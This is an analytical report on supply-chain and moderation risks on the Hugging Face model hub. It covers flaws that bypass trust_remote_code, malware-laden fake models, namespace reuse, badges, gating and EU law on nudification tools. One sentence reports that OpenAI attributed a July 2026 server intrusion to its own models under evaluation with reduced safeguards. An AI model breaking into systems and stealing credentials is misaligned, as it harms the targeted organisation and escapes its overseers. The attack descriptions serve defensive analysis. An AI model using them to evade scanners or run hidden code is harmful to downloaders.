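The `trust_remote_code` setting normally lets users decide whether a repository may run its own Python code. It is off by default in Hugging Face's libraries, and many companies forbid their staff to turn it on. In 2026, researchers showed that flaws in two of these libraries allowed a repository to run code anyway.

Diffusers is a library for models that generate images, video and audio, with about 7 million downloads a month. It checked whether a repository contained code that needed the user's permission, then loaded the repository in a separate step. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes two ways to make the second step run code that the first had missed. A GitHub user, Vancir, reported three more.

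To exploit one of the flaws, an attacker had to change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. An attacker could not time that for a particular victim, but brief changes to a popular model, repeated often enough, would catch some downloaders by chance. Hugging Face's malware scan can take a few minutes, so the harmful version might be gone before the scan finishes. To prevent this, a hub would have to hold back each new version until it passed the scan, which Hugging Face does not do.

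Zaban and Shani reported their two flaws on 19 March. They say Hugging Face released a fixed version on 30 April, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives the date as 1 May. Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in transformers that could let a publisher replace code after the user had agreed to run it. The library prints a warning but still runs the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged this flaw.

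Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a more serious problem in the transformers library. By changing one line of a model's configuration file, an attacker could make the library download and run code from a second repository. The model's own repository would contain no harmful code, so a scanner would find ordinary weights and a configuration file that refers to another repository.

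The attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions between 29 August 2025, when the first came out, and 4 March 2026, when a fix was released. Over the same period, kernels had about 1.7 million downloads, less than 1 percent as many. Downloads don't correspond exactly to computers, but the kernels figure is probably the better guide to how many were exposed. Pluto Security argues that the exposed computers were especially valuable targets, because kernels is common on the servers where companies run their models and keep their credentials.

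The public learned of the flaw late. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's database entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), is dated 24 May, more than eleven weeks after the fix. Nearly three months after it, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly installations. Although a hub can correct its own scanner in a day, it can't make users update their software. It could protect those who haven't updated by searching its repositories for configuration files that exploit a known flaw.

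Hugging Face has itself been a victim of this kind of attack. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of the servers that process uploads, and the intruder then stole credentials and reached several internal systems. Zaban and Shani report that OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that any public model had changed. A hub that ran every uploaded model to test its behavior would have to protect its servers against the same risk.

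### How common are malicious repositories?

The year's most downloaded case was of a kind that Düzgün's scan did not cover. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model with a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. It had more than 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it in May, though that number may be inflated. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer found that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository looked automatically generated, and suspected that the download count was artificial too.

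The table compares the attacks and the library flaws. For the flaws, the third column shows how long users were exposed, because the researchers demonstrated those attacks themselves.

| Case | Found by | How long it lasted | What carried the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k, two models | Düzgün | Five or six days for the first, three or four for the second | A program after the weights, and later the chat template |
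| timdedid, three models | Düzgün | Upload dates unknown; disabled by 28 November | Chat template |
| AI agent, 13 repositories | JFrog | Less than a day | Python code, plus pickle files and a chat template in the first model |
| Fake OpenAI model | HiddenLayer | Under 18 hours, according to Pluto Security | A script that the user had to run |
| diffusers flaws | Zaban and Shani, and Vancir | Six weeks from the first report to the fix | Python code that the permission check missed |
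| transformers configuration flaw | Pluto Security | About six months | Configuration file, with the code in a second repository |

Düzgün's scan turned up five finds among 3,273,389 repositories, or about one in 650,000. Among the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, the rate was about one in 45,000. The scan covered the whole site instead of a sample, so these rates are good evidence that crude template attacks and programs appended to GGUF files were rare on the day of the scan.

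They are much weaker evidence about malware in general. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates, so it would have missed a harmful Python script like the one in the fake OpenAI repository. Researchers also showed in 2021 that a program can be hidden inside the weights, which Düzgün's tool leaves unchanged when it cleans a file. Protect AI's count of 51,700 models is too high because it includes harmless ones. The true number of malicious repositories could be far from either count.

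A single-day scan also misses whatever the hub has already removed. Hugging Face disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories two days before Düzgün's scan, so they could not be among the five. Such a scan will miss more campaigns if they are typically short-lived.

Düzgün found two campaigns online at once, which allows a rough estimate of how many start each year. The average number online equals the number that start each day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. If both campaigns lasted six days, like Mir2k's, that would suggest one new campaign every three days, or about 120 a year. But with a count of only two, chance alone would allow anything from about 15 to 440 a year. The estimate would also fall if timdedid's models had been online for months. Weekly scans would narrow the range considerably and show how long malicious repositories usually stay up.

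## What do verified badges and gated access guarantee?

Hugging Face gives its verified badge to organizations, not to models. An organization is a shared account from which several people can publish, and the badge means that Hugging Face has accepted the organization's link to an email domain, such as ibm.com. Gated access is a separate tool that publishers control, and it requires people to accept conditions before they can download a repository's files. Neither the badge nor the gate involves testing the model.

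### How an organization gets a badge

An administrator enters the email domain in the organization's settings, and Hugging Face reviews it. Hugging Face seems to have published very little about this review. In the forum thread *Organization email domain pending verification*, the user KhalidF asked why a new organization was still "pending". The reply was that Hugging Face regularly reviews these domains and that the badge would appear soon if everything looked good.

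GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, is more explicit about its own badge. According to GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*, an organization gets a "Verified" badge on its profile after it verifies that it owns its domain. Hugging Face may well ask for similar proof. If it does, its badge is decent evidence of who owns an account, because a stranger can't easily show control of openai.com.

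A verified badge is weaker evidence of who made a particular upload. Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* explains that once an organization sets its email domain, any user with a matching address can join. That might be ten people at a small company, or it could be tens of thousands at a university that gives every student an address. Members' roles limit what they can change, and those with only a "read" role can't upload anything, but a badge on a university's account doesn't mean that the university has approved each model there.

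The badge also doesn't secure the account. If an attacker steals the access token of any member who can upload, the attacker's files will appear under the organization's name and badge.

A missing badge doesn't show that an account is fake, either. In the undated GitHub request *Request Organization Verification for "Qwen" (Official Alibaba Tongyi Lab LLM Series)*, myazid asked Hugging Face to verify the account where Alibaba publishes its Qwen models, so the real account apparently had no badge at the time. The request probably didn't come from Alibaba, since it suggested that Hugging Face contact the company through official channels and still contained a placeholder for the number of downloads.

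### Signatures and automated uploads

Three other tools can give users or the hub some evidence about where a particular upload came from.

The oldest verified badge is for signed commits. Git lets people enter any name and email address in a commit, so the name doesn't prove who made it. To sign a commit, the author uses a private key that only they have, and the site checks the signature against a public key in the author's profile. A thief who has only the author's access token can upload files but can't sign the commit with the author's key.

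Trusted Publishers, which Hugging Face introduced on 8 June 2026 according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), is for uploads by automated jobs. Many companies have a job on GitHub or a similar service that publishes each new version of a model. Such a job would normally store a Hugging Face access token, which works until someone revokes it. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes how the new feature avoids this:

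1. On Hugging Face, someone with permission to change the model's repository records which job may upload to it, for example one from a particular GitHub repository.
2. When the job runs, GitHub issues a signed statement that identifies it.
3. Hugging Face checks the signature and compares the job's details with the recorded ones, which must match exactly.
4. The job receives a token that expires after an hour and can change only that one repository.

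The owner can also limit uploads to one branch of the GitHub repository or one workflow file, and Hugging Face recommends doing so. Otherwise, any job in that repository could publish the model.

The name "Trusted Publisher" could mislead users. The Python Package Index, the main site for sharing Python software, has a feature of the same name, and Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, describes its purpose as authenticating an identity from a provider such as GitHub Actions. Hugging Face can therefore confirm that the files came from the expected job, but not that the people who run the job are honest. Someone who publishes malware could set up a Trusted Publisher too.

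A publisher can also sign the model files themselves by computing a hash of each file and signing the list of hashes. Anyone with the publisher's public key can then check that the files are unchanged. This check works wherever the files are stored, so it can confirm that a re-upload is an exact copy. It could also reveal files altered in a break-in at the hub, provided the publisher kept the private key elsewhere.

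Signatures are much less useful for other derivatives. Quantizing a model changes every weights file, so the original signature no longer matches, just as it wouldn't if someone had added a backdoor. The person who quantized the model can sign the new files, but only in their own name.

The table compares what each tool contributes against three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Verified badge | Signed commit | Trusted Publisher | Signed files |
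|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fake account imitates a company | Helps if users look for it | Little help | No help | Helps if users already have the company's key |
| A thief steals an upload token | No help | Helps if users notice the missing signature | Leaves automated jobs with no long-lived token to steal | Helps if the thief doesn't also get the signing key |
| The publisher adds harmful behavior on purpose | No help | No help | No help | No help |

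### The fake Qwen2 models

In October 2026, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) recounts that the attacker presented them as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The attacker targeted people who use the programs Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics cards.

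The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If a user allowed its Python code to run, a script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed any rival miners. Some of the other versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server.

The campaign began in September. Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts involved, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov reported on the campaign on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy from another account was still online.

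The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog didn't catch the fakes. According to Antipov, the scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed what the Python code did.

A badge would probably not have helped much either. The name MENXIANGYU doesn't resemble Alibaba's or Qwen's, and the attacker claimed only to offer a small version of Qwen2. Many honest users publish small or converted versions of Qwen models from little-known accounts. Users can insist on Alibaba's account when they want the original model, but they expect to find derivatives elsewhere. Programs that download a model by name also don't show the user a badge.

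Badges are more useful against impersonation, as in the fake OpenAI repository. Its account was called Open-OSS, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers copied the whole description of OpenAI's real model, which had come out the month before. PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration of a tampered model, also used a look-alike account name. In both cases, a user could have spotted the difference by comparing the account with the company's verified one.

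A much cruder fake had appeared in March. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed Qwen2 model that consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which opened a connection that let an attacker control the victim's computer. At two bytes per weight, a file of that size has room for about 5,000 weights, whereas the smallest real Qwen2 has about half a billion. Even so, when the researchers found the file, every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not finished. The file had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times.

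### Abandoned account names

Software usually identifies a Hugging Face model by its account and name, in the form Author/ModelName. If the author deletes the account, someone else can register the same username, as SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains. The new owner can then upload a malicious model under the old model's name, and any program that still requests that name will download the new files.

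Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this attack in 2025 and called it Model Namespace Reuse. SecurityWeek notes that it can also work when an owner has moved a model to a new name. The model catalogs that Google and Microsoft offer to their cloud customers included models from Hugging Face, so a customer could pick a model from either company's own site and receive an attacker's files.

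This is harder for users to notice than a look-alike name because the name is exactly right. Old tutorials and scripts still refer to it.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warned that the underlying issue still threatened any organization that fetches models by name alone. It is unclear whether Hugging Face has since stopped people from registering abandoned names. Permanently retiring the name of every deleted account that had published a model would fix most of the problem. This would inconvenience few people, since few have a good reason to want a stranger's old username.

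Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact version of a model by its commit identifier. Git computes this identifier from the commit's contents, so the new owner can't put different files behind the old one, and the download would fail instead. But these users miss the real author's later corrections until they change the version themselves.

### Downloads, likes and the trending list

When a model has no badge, many people look at its popularity instead, and attackers know this. The fake OpenAI repository, with its suspicious likes, was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face when HiddenLayer found it.

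Likes on other sites have the same weakness. Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, reports a campaign against gamers on GitHub and Hugging Face that used hundreds of thousands of GitHub stars, the site's equivalent of likes, as part of its deception.

Download counts are hard to interpret even when nobody has inflated them. The fake Qwen2 models had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them for qwen2-tiny. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. A graphics card that mined for weeks should earn much more than that, so most downloads probably didn't lead to a miner that ran for long. Nine machines that seemed to belong to the same cluster started mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

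A high download count can also come from earlier versions of the files. For example, after Mir2k replaced its templates, the earlier downloads still made the models look popular.

Popularity over a long period is better evidence. If thousands of people have used the same version of a model for a year, somebody would probably have noticed a cryptocurrency miner. They would be much less likely to notice that a model gives bad advice on one rare subject. A low number of likes means almost nothing, since most repositories on the site have hardly any.

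### How a gate works

Hugging Face's *Gated models* sets out how a publisher adds a gate and how a user gets through it:

1. The publisher turns on access requests in the repository's settings. They are off by default. The publisher can write conditions and add questions, for instance about the user's company, country and intended use.
2. A user logs in, opens the model's page in a browser and agrees to the conditions. The publisher receives the user's username and email address.
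3. With automatic approval, which is the default, the user gets access immediately. With manual approval, the user waits for the publisher to accept or reject the request.
4. The user downloads the files. A script can do this too, if it has the user's access token.

The publisher can withdraw access at any time without notice, and a rejected user can't ask again. Approval applies to one person, so a company must send a request for each engineer who needs the model. Publishers with a paid plan can set a single gate for a whole collection of repositories.

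Hugging Face normally lets the publisher decide on access requests, although it can impose a gate on a disputed model. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had permission through Meta's website but couldn't get the model on Hugging Face. Someone replied that Meta's employees decide on those requests and that Hugging Face doesn't intervene in principle.

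Gating gives the publisher a list of everyone who asked for access, with the time of each request and the decision. The publisher can use this list to warn users if a flaw is found later. The publisher also has a record that each user accepted the license, which could matter in a legal dispute. The extra steps presumably put off some casual users.

With automatic approval, though, nobody checks the answers. A user can invent an employer and tick a box that promises non-commercial use. The option to block users in the European Union, for models whose license forbids distribution there, relies on the user's IP address, so someone who connects through a server outside the EU will appear to be outside it.

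Gated access gives a publisher information about users without showing them who the publisher is. An anonymous account can gate a malicious model and collect the email addresses and employers of people who request it, so an access request form isn't evidence that the publisher is a serious company.

### When a copy has no gate

Suppose a company publishes a language model and manually reviews each request for access. Ana requests access, and the company approves her request and records her email address. She downloads the model, trains it further on legal documents and uploads the result to a new repository. New repositories have no gate by default, and Ana doesn't add one.

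The company rejected Ben, but he can now download Ana's fine-tune without giving a name. He gets nearly everything the company restricted, since a fine-tune usually keeps most of the original model's abilities. The company's list shows Ana's request but not Ben's download. If the company withdraws Ana's access, she can't download the original again, but her fine-tune stays online. To get it taken down, the company would have to rely on its license or report the repository to Hugging Face.

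If Ana publishes only an adapter, however, Ben still needs the base model, so the company's gate keeps working, at least until someone else publishes a full copy. This gives publishers who care about the gate another reason to ask for adapters instead of merged models.

Full copies of popular models are easy to find. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a forum user had waited a long time for access to several of Meta's Llama models, and another user suggested looking for an ungated version, such as those from Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software. Such a copy doesn't necessarily break the rules, because Meta's Llama license allows redistribution if the new publisher passes on its terms. The license can therefore continue to apply to people who download an ungated copy.

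Gating works best for models that few people have downloaded, such as an early version shared with a small group of researchers. Once thousands of people have the files, any one of them can publish a copy.

### Should hubs verify individuals?

The organization badge doesn't help with most small makers of derivative models. One person with a suitable computer can fine-tune a small model or convert one to GGUF, and that person often has a personal email address, such as one at gmail.com, which doesn't show who they are. There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many derivatives come from individuals, but accounts such as Mir2k and timdedid looked ordinary partly because there are so many like them.

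A hub could require an identity document from everyone who publishes a model. The best argument for this is that attackers can easily return after a removal. The person behind the fake Qwen2 models, for example, was back within days. Needing a new identity document for each account would have made that harder.

But attackers can also buy stolen documents or take over accounts that have already passed the check. The hub would also have to protect the documents it collects, because a collection of passports would be an attractive target for intruders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder in the July break-in reached some internal datasets.

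Anonymous publishing also has value. A researcher might want to release a model that demonstrates a flaw in an employer's product. Someone in a country with strict censorship might publish a version of a model that discusses banned political subjects, and could be in danger if the government obtained the hub's records. Many others don't want their hobby linked to their legal name.

A hub can make attacks harder without collecting names. It could keep repositories from new accounts off the trending list for their first few weeks, which would have excluded the fake OpenAI model if its account was new. It could also limit how many repositories a new account can create in a day. Publishers who want to build a reputation under a pseudonym could sign all their uploads with the same key, so that users could check whether a new model came from the same person as earlier ones.

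Hubs could also offer optional identity checks for individuals, which seem better than compulsory ones. Optional checks would still put some pressure on anonymous publishers, because users might start to distrust every account without a badge.

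## What rules apply, and how does a report lead to removal?

Hugging Face's content policy applies to every account, including those with a badge. Hugging Face's scanners look for malware but can't detect a model's purpose, so the company relies heavily on users to report other violations. Much of this system dates from 2023, the year after a dispute over a fine-tune called GPT-4chan.

### The GPT-4chan dispute

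In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published GPT-4chan on Hugging Face. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model with six billion weights, on more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racism. The model learned to write like the board's users. Kilcher also let it post on /pol/ through automated accounts, which wrote tens of thousands of messages to people who didn't know they were part of an experiment.

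Hugging Face first kept the model online but turned off the feature that lets visitors try a model in their browser. After AI researchers objected, it restricted access to the files and then disabled downloads. By then, people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times.

Hugging Face had reasons to leave the model up. The model card disclosed the training data, and researchers who study hate speech could have used the model to produce test examples. Kilcher also pointed out that it scored higher than GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The files were harmless to open, so Hugging Face had to base its decision on what the model might write and what Kilcher had already done with it.

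Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, study disputes of this kind on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image models. They argue that models are among the hardest things for any platform to moderate, because a model can contain content and is also an open-ended tool. GPT-4chan is an example of both. It held much of what /pol/ users had written and could produce more of it, and a moderator can judge that content much as they would a hateful post. But it would also write whatever later users prompted it to, whether for a hate-speech filter or a harassment campaign, and a moderator can't tell from the file how people will use it.

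Gorwa and Veale conclude that hubs could be a useful point of control, since regulators can reach one company more easily than thousands of scattered developers. They see the methods used so far, such as licenses and restricted access, as important but limited.

### What the content policy forbids

Hugging Face announced an updated policy in June 2023, with consent as its "core value". The current text is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, last captured it on 21 October 2026. The table quotes the policy's main rules for models and states what a moderator would have to decide under each.

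| Subject | Wording | What a moderator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" | The model's purpose |
| Malware | "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" | Its purpose, or perhaps its behavior |
| Sexual content | "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent" | How somebody made or used the content |
| Minors | "any sexual Content involving minors" | What the content shows, whatever its purpose |
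| Deception | "fraudulent, or intentionally deceptive" | The uploader's intent |
| Duty before uploading | "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material | What other people might do with it |

Most of these rules are about purpose or intent. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, points out that this makes abliterated models difficult to judge, because removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean that someone designed it for attacks. Suppose two people upload the same abliterated weights. One model card advertises a tool for breaking into computers, and the other describes a model that rarely refuses requests. The first upload clearly breaks the hacking rule and the second arguably doesn't, although both models have the same abilities. A publisher who loses the first repository could therefore upload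 the weights again with a blander card.

The rule on sexual content has a similar gap, because a file of weights isn't itself a sexual image. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* notes that a model of a real person's likeness produces sexual content only if somebody prompts it to. Hugging Face can read the rule broadly enough to cover a model whose card or file name advertises pornography of a named person. The rule is harder to apply to a general image editor that will make anyone in a photograph appear nude.

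Only the pre-upload duty clearly concerns possible use. It requires uploaders to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" of those two kinds of misuse, and it specifically mentions AI models and other machine-learning files. It may not apply to everyone, because ConductAtlas labels it a duty on Australian users and it uses terms that also appear in an Australian online safety standard covering model distribution platforms. The policy doesn't define "appropriate steps". For an image model, they could mean removing pictures of children from the training data, or just adding a warning to the model card.

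The deception rule would presumably cover a model with a backdoor, or a medical model trained to give a wrong dose. But to apply it, a moderator would have to know about the hidden behavior and be confident that the uploader intended it.

According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy also lets the company "moderate other types of Content" as machine learning raises new problems. Hugging Face can therefore remove a model like GPT-4chan without finding an exact rule against it, so publishers can't always predict what it will remove.

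### What happens after a report

Hugging Face's *Moderation* and Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, which dates from 2023, describe the process:

1. A logged-in user opens the menu at the top of a repository and clicks "Report the repository".
2. The user picks a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and writes a description.
3. The site opens a discussion on the repository's community page, where anyone can read it.
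4. The owner can reply, change the model or remove it. Hugging Face asks owners to make "reasonable efforts" to address reports.
5. If that doesn't settle the matter, Hugging Face's staff can review the report and choose a measure.

Hugging Face therefore expects the owner to act first. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it prefers users and owners to resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". This makes sense for a missing license or a misleading model card, which an owner may be glad to fix, but much less for malware, because the owner is the attacker. Neither the newsletter nor the moderation page sets a deadline for the owner or the staff.

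For a model that users flag as high-risk, the newsletter lists four measures:

| Measure | What changes for someone who wants the model |
|---|---|
| Lower its visibility in the trending list and feeds | Fewer people come across it, but the link and download commands still work |
| Ask the owner to gate it | People have to accept conditions or wait for approval |
| Ask the owner to make it private | Only the owner and people with access to the account can download it |
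| Disable access | Nobody can download it from that repository |

Two of the four measures are requests, which an owner might refuse. Hugging Face can then suspend or close the account under the same policy. All four measures apply to one repository at a time, so if a disabled model has 30 quantized copies under other accounts, those copies stay online until somebody reports them or Hugging Face looks for them.

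A milder option is the "Not For All Audiences" tag, which makes visitors click through a warning before they see the page. Any user can propose the tag, but the owner has to accept it. Like lower visibility, it doesn't prevent downloads by script.

### Reporting in public

On Hugging Face, a report about a comment goes to the moderation team, while a report about a model becomes a public post.

Public reports have advantages for ordinary disputes. Other visitors can see that someone has raised a problem, possibly days before staff look at it. The owner can answer, and experts can join in, as they did over GPT-4chan. The thread also leaves a record that people can compare with later decisions.

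Reporting can, however, expose victims to serious further harm. A woman who finds an adapter on Hugging Face that generates nude images of her has to create an account to use the report button. Her report is a public post, which may send more people to the adapter. The adapter's owner can see her username and reply to her. ConductAtlas also records that reports are subject to the content policy, so Hugging Face can moderate what she writes.

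A public report of malware can also alert the attacker, who can then change the files before staff examine them. The repository's Git history may still preserve the old version.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* gives a private alternative, an email address for safety reports (safety@huggingface.co). But a distressed person who goes straight to the report button might never find it. Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July to ask how people can notify the company that someone used a hosted tool to make intimate images of them. Adding a private option to the existing report button seems an obvious improvement, at least for sexual content and malware.

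### Copyright notices and appeals

Copyright complaints follow a more formal procedure based on the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A copyright holder emails a takedown notice to Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removes the files, the uploader can send a counter-notification disputing the claim. If the counter-notification meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face forwards it to the copyright holder, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, the files may go back up if the copyright holder doesn't act in that time.

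A company could try this route against someone who re-uploads its gated model or ignores its license. The claim might fail because the law is unsettled on whether anyone owns copyright in a model's weights. US copyright protects works that humans create, but a training program computes the weights automatically. The company would have a stronger claim over a chat template or model card that its employees wrote.

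An uploader who disagrees with any other moderation decision can email legal@huggingface.co. Users in the EU can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, and ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face has committed to participating in good faith. Under the EU law that created this kind of appeal, the body's decision doesn't bind either side.

### Does Hugging Face publish removal figures?

Hugging Face doesn't seem to publish regular figures on how many models people report, how many it removes, or how long it takes. Hassan asked the company how many tools it had identified as capable of making intimate images without consent, and how many of those it had removed.

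Other hosts do publish such figures. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reports how many notices it received in each category and how many led to action, and separates content that broke its own guidelines from illegal content. EU law requires such reports from all but the smallest hosts. The European Commission says the first reports in a common format came out in February 2026.

In comments on the draft of that format, Hugging Face (2023) recommended that platforms report false-positive and false-negative rates as well as overall accuracy. This was good advice, because readers can't tell from a count of removals alone whether a hub is deleting harmless models or missing dangerous ones. These rates would be particularly useful from the largest hub.

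### Duties on hosts and duties on makers

The law treats a company that stores a model differently from a person who makes or offers one. This table gives the main duties.

| Law | Duty on the host | Duty on people who make, offer or use the system or image |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Accept notices, remove illegal content once aware of it, and explain decisions | None specific to AI |
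| EU nudification ban | None merely for hosting | Don't offer a prohibited system, or use any AI system to make prohibited images |
| UK Online Safety Act and criminal law | Assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly once aware of it | Don't create or share intimate deepfakes without consent |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Don't knowingly publish such images |

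### The EU's notice-and-action rules

The Digital Services Act covers companies that store and publish other people's content, which almost certainly includes Hugging Face. Under the act, a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of the content and doesn't act quickly. The act also prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads, so Hugging Face doesn't have to test every model to keep its protection.

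Hosts usually learn of illegal content through notices. Article 16 requires a host to let anyone submit one electronically, with the content's exact address and an explanation of why it is illegal. The host must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay, and tell the sender the result. But a notice establishes that the host knew only if a careful company could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about an illegal photograph easily meets that test, but one about a model may not, because the sender would have to show what the model does and why that makes the model itself illegal.

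When a host restricts content, Article 17 requires it to give the uploader reasons. This applies whether the host removes the content or only makes it less visible, and whether the content broke the law or the host's own policy. The reasons may identify the person who sent the notice only where strictly necessary. Hugging Face's report button publishes the reporter's username, which is hard to reconcile with that protection unless Hugging Face treats its email addresses as the official route for notices.

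The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to national law and, in exceptional cases, other EU laws, as Virkkunen (2026) explains in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*. An abliterated language model can therefore break Hugging Face's policy without being illegal content under the DSA.

Stricter duties apply to platforms that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms, which include X (formerly Twitter), must assess and reduce the risks their services create. The DSA Observatory's *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026) reports that the Commission opened DSA proceedings after X's AI tool, Grok, produced an estimated three million sexualized images in 11 days. Hugging Face is probably below the threshold. Nvidia put the hub's total at just over 18 million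 users worldwide, although the legal count also includes visitors without accounts.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text of the amendment.

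A provider, roughly the person or company that develops a system and offers it under its own name, breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make such images.
- Such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

The second test goes further than most of Hugging Face's policy, because a provider can fail it without bad intent. For example, a provider might offer an image editor for changing the color of clothes. If the editor also undresses people in response to a plain request, and has no filter to stop this, the provider has probably broken the law.

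The ban on use is narrower. It applies only to a deployer who uses a system in order to make prohibited material, so it doesn't cover accidental results. The AI Act also excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons, which leaves most individual abusers to national criminal law.

The introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including cleaner training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and a way to report misuse. These should match the state of the art and be reasonable for the system. If people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for instance as open source. The release method matters because someone who publishes weights can't add a filter to copies already downloaded.

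Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. It didn't name Hugging Face among the recipients. A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

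### Does the ban reach a model hub?

It is unclear how much of what Hugging Face hosts falls under the ban, partly because the ban covers AI systems. The AI Act's introduction says that a model isn't a system on its own and becomes one when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. This leads to odd results:

| Upload | Is it an AI system? | Does it seem to fall under the ban? |
|---|---|---|
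| A web tool on Hugging Face that undresses people in photos | Yes, since it has a model and an interface | Yes, if it lacks adequate safeguards |
| The weights of a general image editor | Probably not on their own | Unclear |
| An adapter for nude images of a named actress | Probably not on its own | Unclear, despite its obvious purpose |

The adapter has the clearest harmful purpose of the three, but the ban might not cover it because it is only a component. However, the regulation's discussion of corrective measures mentions open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to cover at least some downloadable files. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems also doesn't apply to prohibited practices.

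The phrase "significant technical modification" is also unclear. A company might publish an image model that refuses to undress people, and a stranger might publish an adapter that removes the refusal. Adding the adapter takes little skill, but it changes the model. The company is probably safe if this counts as significant, but otherwise it may have to guard against changes it can't control.

It is also unclear whether a hobbyist who uploads a free model is a provider, since the AI Act defines placing a product on the market in terms of commercial activity. The status of someone who re-uploads a model is even less clear, because that person didn't develop it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so it may soon answer some of these questions, although only courts can settle them.

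Hugging Face is probably not the provider of a tool that a user built and uploaded. The AI Act leaves the DSA's protection for hosts in place, but the ban should make that protection easier to lose, because a notice can now cite a specific EU law that the tool breaks. A hub that ignored a clear notice about a nudification tool would take a serious legal risk.

Critics want to hold Hugging Face responsible for more than its response to notices. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit of image-editing tools on the site, argues that Hugging Face also helps users compare and optimize these tools. This could matter legally because EU courts have reserved the host's protection for companies with a neutral role. Many of the tools also run on Hugging Face's own servers, so the company does more than store files. The Commission told Brandstätter in July that it was examining the audit's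 findings (*Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, 2026).

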